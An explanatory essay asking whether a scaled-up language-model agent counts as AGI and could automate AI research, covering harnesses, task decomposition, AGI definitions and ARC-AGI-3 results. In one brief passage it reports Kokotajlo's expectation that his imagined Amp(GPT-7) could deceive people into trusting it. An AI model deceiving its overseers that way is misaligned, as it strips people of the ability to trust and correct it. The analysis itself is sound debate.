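# Would a scaled-up language-model agent be AGI, and what would it still lack to automate AI research?

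## The proposed system and the two questions about it

A language-model agent is a computer program built around a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. The program runs the model in a loop. The model reads the current state of a task, acts through a tool such as a web browser or command line, reads the result and picks the next action. These agents already write software and fill in online forms. People disagree about whether a scaled-up agent would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with several competing definitions that all refer to something like the breadth of human ability. They also disagree about whether it could do AI research without people. Forecasters care about the research question because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development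 of more capable AI, which speeds it up further.

### The parts, and a small job for them

The proposed system is built around a large multimodal model, meaning a language model that can also take in or produce images, sound, video or screen actions. A model that takes in screenshots and outputs mouse clicks can use most of the programs an office worker uses.

Text prediction gives such a model broad knowledge but little practice at completing tasks, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The proposal is to do this on many kinds of real work, such as fixing bugs, analysing data and preparing accounts. This is easiest for verifiable tasks, whose results somebody can check easily and reliably. A strategy memo, for example, is much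 harder to grade than code, which either passes its tests or fails them.

The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. By default, the network does not change while it works, and a new session keeps nothing from the last. To make up for this, the harness lets the model save notes in files and gives them back to it when they are needed. The harness can also start more copies of the model, which makes recursive task decomposition possible: one copy splits a task into subtasks and hands them to other copies, which may split theirs again, until each piece is small enough to do directly. Each copy that split a task then combines the results. All the copies can share one network and differ only in the instructions and documents they are given.

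Suppose a researcher asks the system to find out whether a small language model learns arithmetic faster if it is trained on easy sums first. The copy that receives the request, the lead, writes a plan and saves it to a file. It assigns one copy to look for earlier work on the ordering of training data and another to build the experiment. The builder splits its job into a generator of sums, a training script and a set of tests, and assigns each to a further copy. Once the tests pass, the lead starts ten training runs, five on sums in order of difficulty and five on the same sums shuffled, because a single pair of runs could differ by chance.

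One run crashes for lack of memory. The copy in charge of it reads the error message, halves the number of sums per training step and restarts. This fixes the crash but makes the comparison unfair, because the run now also differs from the other nine in the number of sums per step. If a checking copy catches the problem, the lead restarts all ten runs with the new setting. Otherwise, the mistake goes into the final report. Suppose a copy does catch it, and the runs with easy sums first learn faster early on but finish no better. The lead can then report this and stop, try longer sums, or conclude that the question was never worth ten runs.

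### Amp(GPT-7)

Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) gave an early and detailed version of this design in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a post written as part of an investigation for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so twelve OOMs are a factor of a trillion. Kokotajlo imagines that a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and asks what AI projects could build in the next five years. The fairy makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match, but leaves human knowledge of AI unchanged. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train. After the fairy's visit, OpenAI could have used 10³⁵ FLOP.

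The figure comes from a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, using only the knowledge of the day. Her median was roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, which implies even odds that the fairy's gift would be enough. Kokotajlo put the chance at 90%, and said it would be 99% if he went only by his own view and made no allowance for other people's judgement or for unknowns.

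To back this up, he sketched five things one could build. Four were an enormous game-playing network, a simulated evolution of intelligent creatures, an automated search through engineering designs, and a simulated brain. The other was Amp(GPT-7), a giant language model "amplified" by an organised set of calls to itself.

GPT-7 here is an imaginary model with 10¹⁷ parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), trained on all the world's video, audio and text using about 10³⁴ FLOP. The public then writes a large library of functions for it. Many are prompts for tasks such as breaking a vague question into concrete ones, making a plan for a goal, or scoring a text for accuracy. Others are tools, such as a web search, a click on some part of a page, or a command that makes a new version of GPT-7 and trains it on chosen data. GPT-7 also trains on the library so that it can use the functions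 and write more.

Next, Kokotajlo arranges the functions into what he calls a bureaucracy. In his fact-checking example, one function cuts a text into paragraphs, another extracts the factual claims, a third writes a search query for each claim, and a fourth compares the search results with the claim. A function that writes articles can then call the fact-checker as one of its steps. The largest bureaucracy would be an agent. It would take in new data, condense them into notes to its future self and material for further training, make plans and carry them out, and pass along a text file stating its goals.

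The rest of the compute budget goes to artificial evolution. Kokotajlo imagines 50,000 bureaucracies that each run for 100 million function calls, after which the best ones reproduce, and the process repeats for 50,000 generations. That makes 2.5 × 10¹⁷ calls. He allows six FLOP per parameter for each token (a short piece of text), or 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per token for a model of this size. The total is about 1.5 × 10³⁵ FLOP if each call uses no more than one token, which is very little for a call.

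Kokotajlo did not expect anyone to get twelve more orders of magnitude of compute soon. In the discussion under *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, he explained that he meant the hypothetical to set an upper limit on the compute required. Someone who becomes confident that a trillionfold increase would be enough must assign less probability to larger requirements, and he argued that some of that probability should move to increases of a millionfold or less. One of his reviewers answered that a plan for making something with 10¹² dollars is no evidence that 10⁶ dollars would be enough. They disagree about timing, and one can judge the design without settling that.

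In a comment on the original post, a reader asked by what mechanism a system like GPT-7 would transform anything. Kokotajlo replied that Amp(GPT-7) would be advanced, able to plan and strategically aware, criteria he took from a report by Joe Carlsmith. He thought it could deceive people into trusting it, and he expected it to automate a significant fraction of the economy and, in particular, to speed up AI research a good deal. The reader did not really disagree, but would have struggled to explain how such a system would get from its training to any of this, and was unsure how much it would act as an agent. Kokotajlo agreed that somebody should write that explanation, but said he had not made it a priority. Instead, he suggested listing the skills that the feared or hoped-for system would need, then asking whether the training rewards each of them, whether the network is big enough to develop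 them, and whether the training goes on long enough that it probably will.

Companies now sell several parts of the proposed system, at a far smaller scale than 10³⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a model that browses the web, fills in forms, analyses scientific data and troubleshoots software from what appears on the screen. The model runs in OpenAI's harness, Codex, and another developer added it to the harness of its coding agent, Devin, on launch day. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed it for jobs including building a valuation workbook and drafting an investment memo.

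The choice of harness measurably affects performance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a 2026 test in his newsletter in which several models optimised code for Ascend chips. The Claude Code harness gave the best absolute scores, while OpenAI's GPT model did well in Codex.

By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running sixteen or more, according to OpenAI figures reported by the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). People start these agents themselves, and the figures don't measure how often an agent divides its work among further copies.

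### The stages of AI research

Most AI research, including the arithmetic study above, goes round a cycle of six stages.

1. Choose a question. Does the order of the training data matter enough to spend computing time on?
2. Design an experiment that could answer it, such as ten runs on the same sums in two different orders.
3. Write the code.
4. Run it, which includes watching for crashes and repairing them.
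5. Interpret the results. Did the ordering cause the early lead, or did the change in the memory setting?
6. Decide what to do next, which may mean a new question, a better experiment or giving up.

In the arithmetic example, a person did the first stage and the system did the rest. The stages also differ in how quickly mistakes show up. Tests expose many coding mistakes within minutes, but a poor choice of question may go unnoticed for months. The skill of choosing promising questions and experiments before the results are known is called research judgement, or research taste.

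To some extent, agents do well on the middle stages and badly at the two ends. OpenAI's researchers told the company that they still choose promising directions better than its agents do, ixbt.com reports. But agents' results in the middle stages vary by task. They succeeded in 79% of cases when researchers had them monitor a training run and 72% when they answered a technical question, but only 29% when they built the environments in which models train and take tests, and 25% when they wrote code that serves finished models. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which jobs they hand over as the models improved, so the percentages partly reflect what people chose to delegate.

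### Is it AGI, and can it automate AI research?

Whether a system is AGI depends on the breadth of its abilities and on the definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Automating AI research involves only one occupation, but AI would have to do the whole cycle, from choosing questions to judging results, without people.

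The two questions can have different answers because OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a system to beat people at only "most" paid work. A system could do that and still need people to pick research questions. GPT-6 Astra is an example if OpenAI's assessment of it is right. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the model likely marks the onset of AGI. Yet OpenAI's specialists say that the key ideas behind it and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people. Those who work on post-training and safety credited people with every main idea. Some of the pre-training researchers had developed solutions jointly with Codex, and one said that an agent had suggested important ideas.

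The reverse case is a system that automates AI research without being AGI. Kokotajlo's sketch of automated engineering mentions antennas designed by an evolutionary search program, which repeatedly generated a shape, simulated it and changed it. The antennas flew on a NASA spacecraft and performed far better than the contractor's design they replaced. A similar program for AI research would propose a change to a training method, train small models to test it, keep what helps, and use the results to choose its next target. It would need no people within its field, but it could not draft a lease or plan a holiday. Nobody has built a program that covers this whole cycle, and it may be impossible because choosing good questions may take broad knowledge of the world. But that would be an empirical finding about research, so a definition should not assume it.

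Accelerating AI research means using AI to make progress faster while people still do part of the work, which is a weaker achievement than automating it. So far, the evidence from inside OpenAI is about acceleration. According to ixbt.com, its agents now complete on their own 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. (A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes at a stated success rate.) Even if both percentages reached 100%, OpenAI would not have automated research as long as a person still had to think of the tasks.

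Safety ratings call for the same care. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, which the outlet explains as the ability to speed up the development of new AI. When his reader pressed him, Kokotajlo also claimed only a speed-up for Amp(GPT-7).

Four views dominate the argument, and a person can hold more than one. Some people count such a system as AGI because of the range of work it can do. Franzen reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took that side when he closed the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Others expect the system to automate AI research. Kokotajlo thinks that systems able to finish month-long tasks would probably do so, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. The physicist David Deutsch holds that a general intelligence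 must be able to disobey, and he measures machines against explanatory creativity, the human ability to guess and criticise new explanations that were not contained in the data. A fourth group thinks the system would still lack something basic, such as lasting learning, reliability or a grasp of the physical world. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) offers memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight as candidates, but leaves open what is missing.

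## The case that such a system counts as AGI

Most people who already count language-model agents as AGI judge intelligence by what a system can do across many tasks, regardless of how it works internally. On that basis, Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Norvig, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that 2023 chatbots such as ChatGPT had achieved the most important parts of AGI.

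They first contrast language models with older AI. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, only diagnosed bacterial infections, and Deep Blue only played chess. Even programs that learned several tasks were confined to tasks that engineers had chosen in advance. A language model can attempt tasks that nobody had in mind when they built it. In one of their examples, a user defines a made-up word, "equiantonyms", in one sentence as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, then asks for some. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from the text it is given while its network stays the same.

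The essay also cites the breadth of topics, tasks, languages and media, such as images and sound, that models can handle. A large enough collection of narrow skills might cover all of these, so the strongest part of the argument is in-context learning, which extends a model's range beyond its training data to whatever a user can describe.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. They compared these models with ENIAC, a slow and unreliable machine from 1945 that is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were far better, but ENIAC was already general. Agüera y Arcas repeated the point after GPT-6 Astra came out. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that he treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic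 but can do nothing else, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

The essay's claim covers information tasks that people can do, that a user can state in ordinary language, and whose results are measurable. Anyone who accepts the argument for ChatGPT should also accept it for a scaled-up agent, which could do everything ChatGPT did and more. But the restriction to measurable results excludes much of what professionals are paid to do, such as writing a strategy memo, whose quality nobody knows how to measure.

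Some critics say that real intelligence needs a different design, such as explicit symbols and logical rules. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish between prescriptive and empirical forms of this objection. Prescriptive critics insist that an AGI must work in a certain way, however well it performs. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that passing a good test should be enough, and that if it isn't, people should fix the test. Empirical critics predict that the current design will fail, which a system with that design can refute by passing the test.

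### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

Chen, Belkin and colleagues, a team of two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, made a newer version of the argument in a 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and say that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, although humans clearly qualify and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't. They judge machines the way people judge each other, after some conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.

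Chen and colleagues group the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which the team doesn't require because few humans achieve it. They judge that leading models have reached the first two. They cite a Turing test from March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. GPT-4.5 has since been superseded, but the result concerns the lowest tier, which newer models presumably still meet.

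The comment answers several objections with imagined cases. One objection is that general intelligence requires goals of its own, but the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a source that gives accurate answers only when asked, would still be intelligent. Another is that it requires a body, but people would call an alien intelligent if it only talked to them by radio. Models do need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

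Several philosophers objected in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin's objection is the most serious for anyone who judges by behaviour. He imagines a look-up table that holds a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. It would give all the right outputs, but nobody would call it intelligent. The table would be bigger than the visible universe, but he thinks its size doesn't matter, because the example is meant to show that good output and intelligence are different things.

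Maudlin also denies that it is a bias to treat humans and machines differently. A shopper can usually identify fruit at a glance, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that people have been making convincing fake fruit. In the same way, he thinks, good conversation is strong evidence of intelligence in a person, who presumably does it much as other people do, but weaker evidence in a machine that engineers trained on human conversation.

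This is a good objection to the claim that language models have what humans have. It matters much less if "AGI" names a level of capability. A look-up table that could prepare the accounts, fix the software and run the experiments would change the economy as much as a thinking machine would. OpenAI's definition and most of the others below are about capability in this sense. Deutsch rejects behavioural tests altogether, so higher scores don't affect his view.

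Daniel Story, another of the philosophers, objected more narrowly that the comment's definition refers to nearly everything a human mind can do, which arguably includes controlling a body. If so, the radio alien may be intelligent but would fail the definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, similarly objects that the team slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Both objections are right that the imagined cases fall short. The cases make it plausible that something can be intelligent without a body or goals, but they don't show that it can do almost everything a person can, which the comment needs.

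### Brockman and Huang on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious in his full remarks than in the slogan he closed the September briefing with. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him as saying it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to look back on about this time, and perhaps this model, as when AGI was created. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it.

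Brockman judges AGI by what a system can do. When his interviewer suggested that a real AGI would keep learning, whereas today's agents only write things down, Brockman called it a detail whether a system stores its memories in its network or in a scratchpad. He cares more about whether it can learn from the user and adapt to what the user needs, and he said that scratchpads had gone "unreasonably far". Astra's use of computers also impressed him, because a model that can work from the screen no longer needs a special connection to each program.

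Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He had already said in March that "we've achieved AGI" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*), so Astra did not change his mind. Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI used for Astra, and it invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February (TNW, 2026, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*). This financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to want an argument, and he gave none. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*).

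Several people have tried to define AGI carefully, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called it an "irrelevant marketing term". We can check Astra against these definitions.

### Four definitions

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this phrase contains a value judgement, because wages, regulation and institutions determine which work counts as valuable. The charter also makes no exception for physical work, which makes up a lot of paid work, so a system that only works through a screen would have to outperform humans at enough other work to make up for the nursing, cooking and building it can't do.

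No benchmark directly measures the charter's definition. The nearest evidence in OpenAI's launch table comes from tests of computer use and professional work. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (which gives partial credit), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1% on AutomationBench, so progress is fast. But the table doesn't include scores for human workers, so it can't show whether Astra outperforms them, as the charter's definition requires.

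*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) grades systems separately on performance and generality. It counts a system as general if it can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, so a system doesn't need a body to qualify. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system beats everyone. The paper rates Deep Blue as a narrow Virtuoso system and ChatGPT and similar chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI.

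This scheme explains much of the disagreement. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right that general AI existed in 2023, if Emerging AGI is enough. Someone who reserves the term for Competent AGI or better could disagree with them without disputing any facts about ChatGPT. Astra would be Competent AGI if it matched the typical skilled adult at *most* kinds of cognitive work. It does at mathematics and much programming, but nobody has run the comparison across the range of tasks the definition covers.

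Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a single score in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). An AGI, for them, matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They borrow a theory from the psychology of human intelligence and divide cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10%:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
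- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored in the high fifties, though both models are now old. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories. A total score can hide a gap like this, because a system with 90% might be slightly weak in all ten areas, or excellent in nine and incapable in the tenth.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks all such lists of skills measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, taking into account what the system already knew and how much experience it needed. If one program reached master level at chess after a hundred games and another after a hundred million, Chollet would call the first more intelligent. Chen and colleagues consider the level reached, not the ten years the chess master took to reach it.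 A test probably couldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what "intelligence" should mean.

The scores below come from September 2026 or earlier, before GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Definition | What it measures | Scores | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Whether autonomous systems outperform people at most economically valuable work | No overall score. GPT-6 Astra: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 41.4% on AutomationBench | Not shown |
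| *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues) | Performance against skilled adults, and breadth of tasks | History: Emerging AGI for ChatGPT and other chatbots of 2023 | At least Emerging; Competent is plausible but unproven |
| *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Ten cognitive abilities, 10% each | History: GPT-4 27%, GPT-5 in the high fifties | GPT-5 fell well short; these scores don't settle the matter for Astra |
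| Chollet's definition | Efficiency at learning new skills | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. History: under 1% for every model at the test's launch | ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI |
| Informal definition (Chen and colleagues) | Almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do | No numerical score; two of three tiers of evidence | AGI, in the team's judgement |

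### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to test Chollet's idea. A player gets a series of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to try actions, work out how the game behaves from the results, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games require only basic knowledge that all people share, so facts learned from the internet should help little.

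The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions they use. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the foundation set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. People have solved every game, though not every player necessarily solved them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

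*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. By September, Astra had been tested in two setups on games that ARC Prize keeps off its public site. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory.

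OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings in the harness, while the model produced a sixth as much output. When OpenAI's staff watched Sol play in July, they noticed that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary.

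Astra's results show the same effect. In the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. In the Provider Adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning switched off. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning (35.2%) than at the low setting. One guess is that a model without private reasoning has to think in visible text, some of which survives to the next turn.

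TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that OpenAI earned the higher score with an assembled system but sells a model. TNW also objects to the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol got that score in the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% in that harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a huge jump. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives the model everything needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down, which the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to manage.

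OpenAI replies that its customers already use the two settings and that it didn't design them for this test. A human player remembers on turn ten what she was thinking on turn nine, so a test that removes this memory only from the model could make the model look worse than it is. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* mentions this kind of error, in which a test-taker appears stupid because they are unfamiliar with the procedure or have trouble perceiving the questions.

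OpenAI has the stronger argument in this dispute when the question is whether a language-model *agent* is AGI. The agent consists of a model and a harness, so it would be strange to judge it without the harness. But it matters what the harness contributes. If it included hints about mazes and patrols, it would supply some of the solution, and its programmers would deserve some of the credit. As ARC Prize describes it, the Provider Adapter only preserves the model's own thoughts, so it supplies memory rather than part of the solution.

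The same distinction applies to Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% in the Standard harness. Strands Agents, a team that develops an open-source harness, says it got 99.95% from the same model, and TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. If neither harness contains help with the games, Opus 5 could already learn them in July, and the published scores badly understated its ability.

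Even the 62.7% is impressive compared with the average tester's 48%. The two figures come from different sets of games, so the comparison is rough, but the public games were easier for Sol than the test as a whole. In the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing humans from AI, but it now accepts that Astra has passed human parity on this measure.

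This is the best evidence so far that a language-model agent can learn something new as quickly as a person, but it covers only one kind of efficiency. The Standard run cost $26,098, while human testers received roughly $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. Astra had also already undergone an enormous amount of training. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn and reason much better. ARC Prize adds that the evidence is limited because its games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

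ARC Prize had not moved the goalposts in this case, since it had said at the launch in March that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The accusation is fairer against some others. Forrester, an analyst firm, notes that Marcus helped develop the ten-ability definition and then answered Huang with a different list of ten tasks, taken from a bet. Several of those tasks look to Forrester more like superintelligence. Chen and colleagues are harsher about critics who always predict that AI will fail at something just beyond its current abilities, and call this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

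### The AGI Society's review and the problem of uneven ability

A week after Astra's release, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model against tests that researchers have proposed over the past 75 years. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, notes that neither Brockman nor Huang defined AGI or specified a standard of evidence, and that no test is generally accepted.

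The proposals include the Turing test, ARC-AGI, the Coffee Test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, in which a machine must do the jobs people are paid for. They also include the ten tasks from Marcus's bet, which he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage would accept success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality. The society found evidence for Astra on several dimensions of intelligence, but nobody had tested it directly on others. For the Turing test, the review relies on results from earlier GPT models.

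In its review, the society also warns against crediting one system with the combined achievements of several. Within days of the AGI claims, for example, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased, more capable model produced the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and check it. The warning applies less strongly here, since a harness could give the hard mathematics to one model and the checking to another. But the AGI claim would then have to be about the combination, and somebody would have to test that combination.

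The most common objection to calling Astra AGI is that its abilities are uneven. Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Independent test results partly support him. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the firm Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as the model it replaced. Astra was less prone to making up facts than that model and better at long office tasks, but worse at banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents.

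Chen and colleagues reply that human ability is uneven too. Children, ordinary adults and Einstein all have general intelligence, at different levels and with different strengths. A brilliant physicist may be hopeless at languages, and nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence. It therefore seems unfair to require a machine to be good at everything.

This reply works against anyone who thinks a single silly mistake disproves AGI, but it works less well against Walsh. The physicist's weak spots are mostly things she never learned, and she could improve at many of them with a few months of practice. She isn't worse than a child at anything basic. A model may solve a research problem and then fail at something any child can do, and its users may have no idea in advance where it will fail.

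The unevenness also weakens the evidence from tests. When a person passes a law exam, the examiners can assume that she has many related abilities they didn't check. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves say this assumption fails for models, because developers often train them narrowly on the types of question in the exam. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of other abilities in a model than in a person. Someone arguing that a model is AGI needs more tests, covering more kinds of work, than an employer needs to hire a human.

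How uneven a system's abilities can be depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter requires outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves room for some ridiculous failures. ARC Prize defines AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", so a single human skill that a system could never acquire would disqualify it. Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, two leading AI researchers, think the remaining gaps are basic.

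Adding copies of the agent would fill only some of the gaps in its abilities. A copy that is poor at arithmetic can call a calculator, and a copy with too long a job can split it up. But the copies may all run on one network, in which case they share its weaknesses. If none of them can tell whether a diagram makes sense, passing it to each other won't help unless one of them can break the problem into steps that the network can do.

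## The case that it could automate AI research

The argument has four premises: AI research divides into subtasks; language models can do each subtask or learn to do it; a harness can combine the results into finished research; and that research yields better models, which do the next round better. The first three would be enough for automation. The fourth would make progress build on itself. Someone could accept the first three and reject the fourth, because even if a system did all the work of AI research, improvements might get harder to make as fast as the system got better at making them.

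The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that models can do the subtasks of AI research, which it lists as finding optimisations in complicated software, designing and testing training experiments, and building the interfaces through which people use models. It treats much of this work as software engineering, which models already do at a high level. That is probably a fair description of how AI researchers spend most of their time. But full automation requires models to do every subtask, and the software engineering argument applies best to coding and running experiments. It gives little reason to expect that a model can choose which questions to research.

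### Splitting and merging

Recursive task decomposition also needs checks and retries. After a copy splits a task and delegates the pieces, it checks each result that comes back. If a result fails, the copy retries that piece with a note about what went wrong, or splits the task differently. It then merges the accepted results and checks the whole before returning it to whoever assigned the task.

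Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei used a version of this in 2018 for iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI on tasks too hard for a person to judge directly. A person answers a difficult question with the help of several copies of a model, each of which takes a subquestion. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer by itself. In the next round, the person works with copies of the improved model, which may be able to help with harder questions.

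Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried decomposition on whole books in 2021. Their model, a version of GPT-3, summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until one summary covered the book. People could judge a single step without reading the whole book. The results matched human summaries for only about one book in twenty, but the method produced sensible summaries of texts far too long for the model to read at once. A research project is harder to split up than a book, because it has no divisions as obvious as consecutive passages.

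In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the model chooses how to split the user's text. The harness stores the text as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only a description of it, such as its length and first few words. The model then writes code that splits the text and calls a model on the pieces, in a loop of thousands of calls if necessary. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a similar design as a stack, like the one an ordinary program uses to keep track of its functions. Each call opens a fresh context for its subproblem and returns only the answer, so the top-level model's context can stay short however much text the other calls process.

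One test in Zhang and colleagues' paper required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, scored 0.1 out of 100 on its own. It scored 58 when it could delegate to the smaller GPT-5 mini, and 76 when those helpers could also delegate, down to three levels. The list fitted easily into GPT-5's context, so the gain came from doing the comparisons in small pieces.

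Recursion contributed less to another result. On questions about collections of 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than fits in GPT-5's context, the system got 91% right with one level of delegation and 88% with none, just by keeping the documents outside the context and searching them with code. With a different model, Qwen3-Coder, a second level of delegation cut the score on one task from 48 to 26. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors, and each extra level created more chances for them.

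### How errors add up

Suppose a project takes 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and the system gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of finishing without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to 90%.

A check can make the system more reliable without making the model better at the work itself. If it catches nine errors in ten and the system redoes those steps, the error rate per step falls from 1% to just over 0.1%, since some second attempts also fail. At 0.1%, a project of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of finishing without an uncaught error, about the same as a project of 100 steps at 1%. To keep the same chance of success, a project ten times as long needs a tenth as many uncaught errors per step.

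This is too pessimistic for some research. A crashed run wastes an hour, and a typo in a chart label may do no harm. It is about right for mistakes that invalidate everything after them, such as letting test data leak into the training set.

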